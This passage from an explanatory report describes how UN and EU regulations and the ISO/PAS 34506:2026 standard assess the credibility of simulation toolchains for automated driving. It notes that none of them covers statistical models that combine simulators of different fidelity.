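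UN and EU rules call this kind of review a credibility assessment. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which support a human driver, has an annex on it. The assessment in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules in March, mainly to add requirements for automated parking, and left the credibility criteria unchanged.

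ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the standard that Highways News reported, on 7 October 2026. It sets out criteria and procedures for assessing and qualifying simulators and other virtual test environments, whether or not the driving system's actions affect what it senses next. According to Highways News, the assessment covers the environment's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The standard can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. An earlier ISO summary of the draft also mentions tests that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to a simulation.

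Neither ISO's published scope nor these descriptions of the UN texts mention combining results from simulators of different fidelity. The ISO scope also excludes assessing individual simulation models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, and the driving system's own performance. A developer could therefore show that each of two simulators suits its purpose without showing that the statistical model linking them is accurate.

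The UN's documentation requirements could still apply to that model if the developer treats it and both simulators as one toolchain. The developer would then have to state where the paired runs came from, which scenarios they cover, and how many failures the method misses on held-out tests. It is still unclear how large an error an authority would accept. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points still unsettled at a May 2026 UN workshop on using virtual testing more widely in vehicle regulation.
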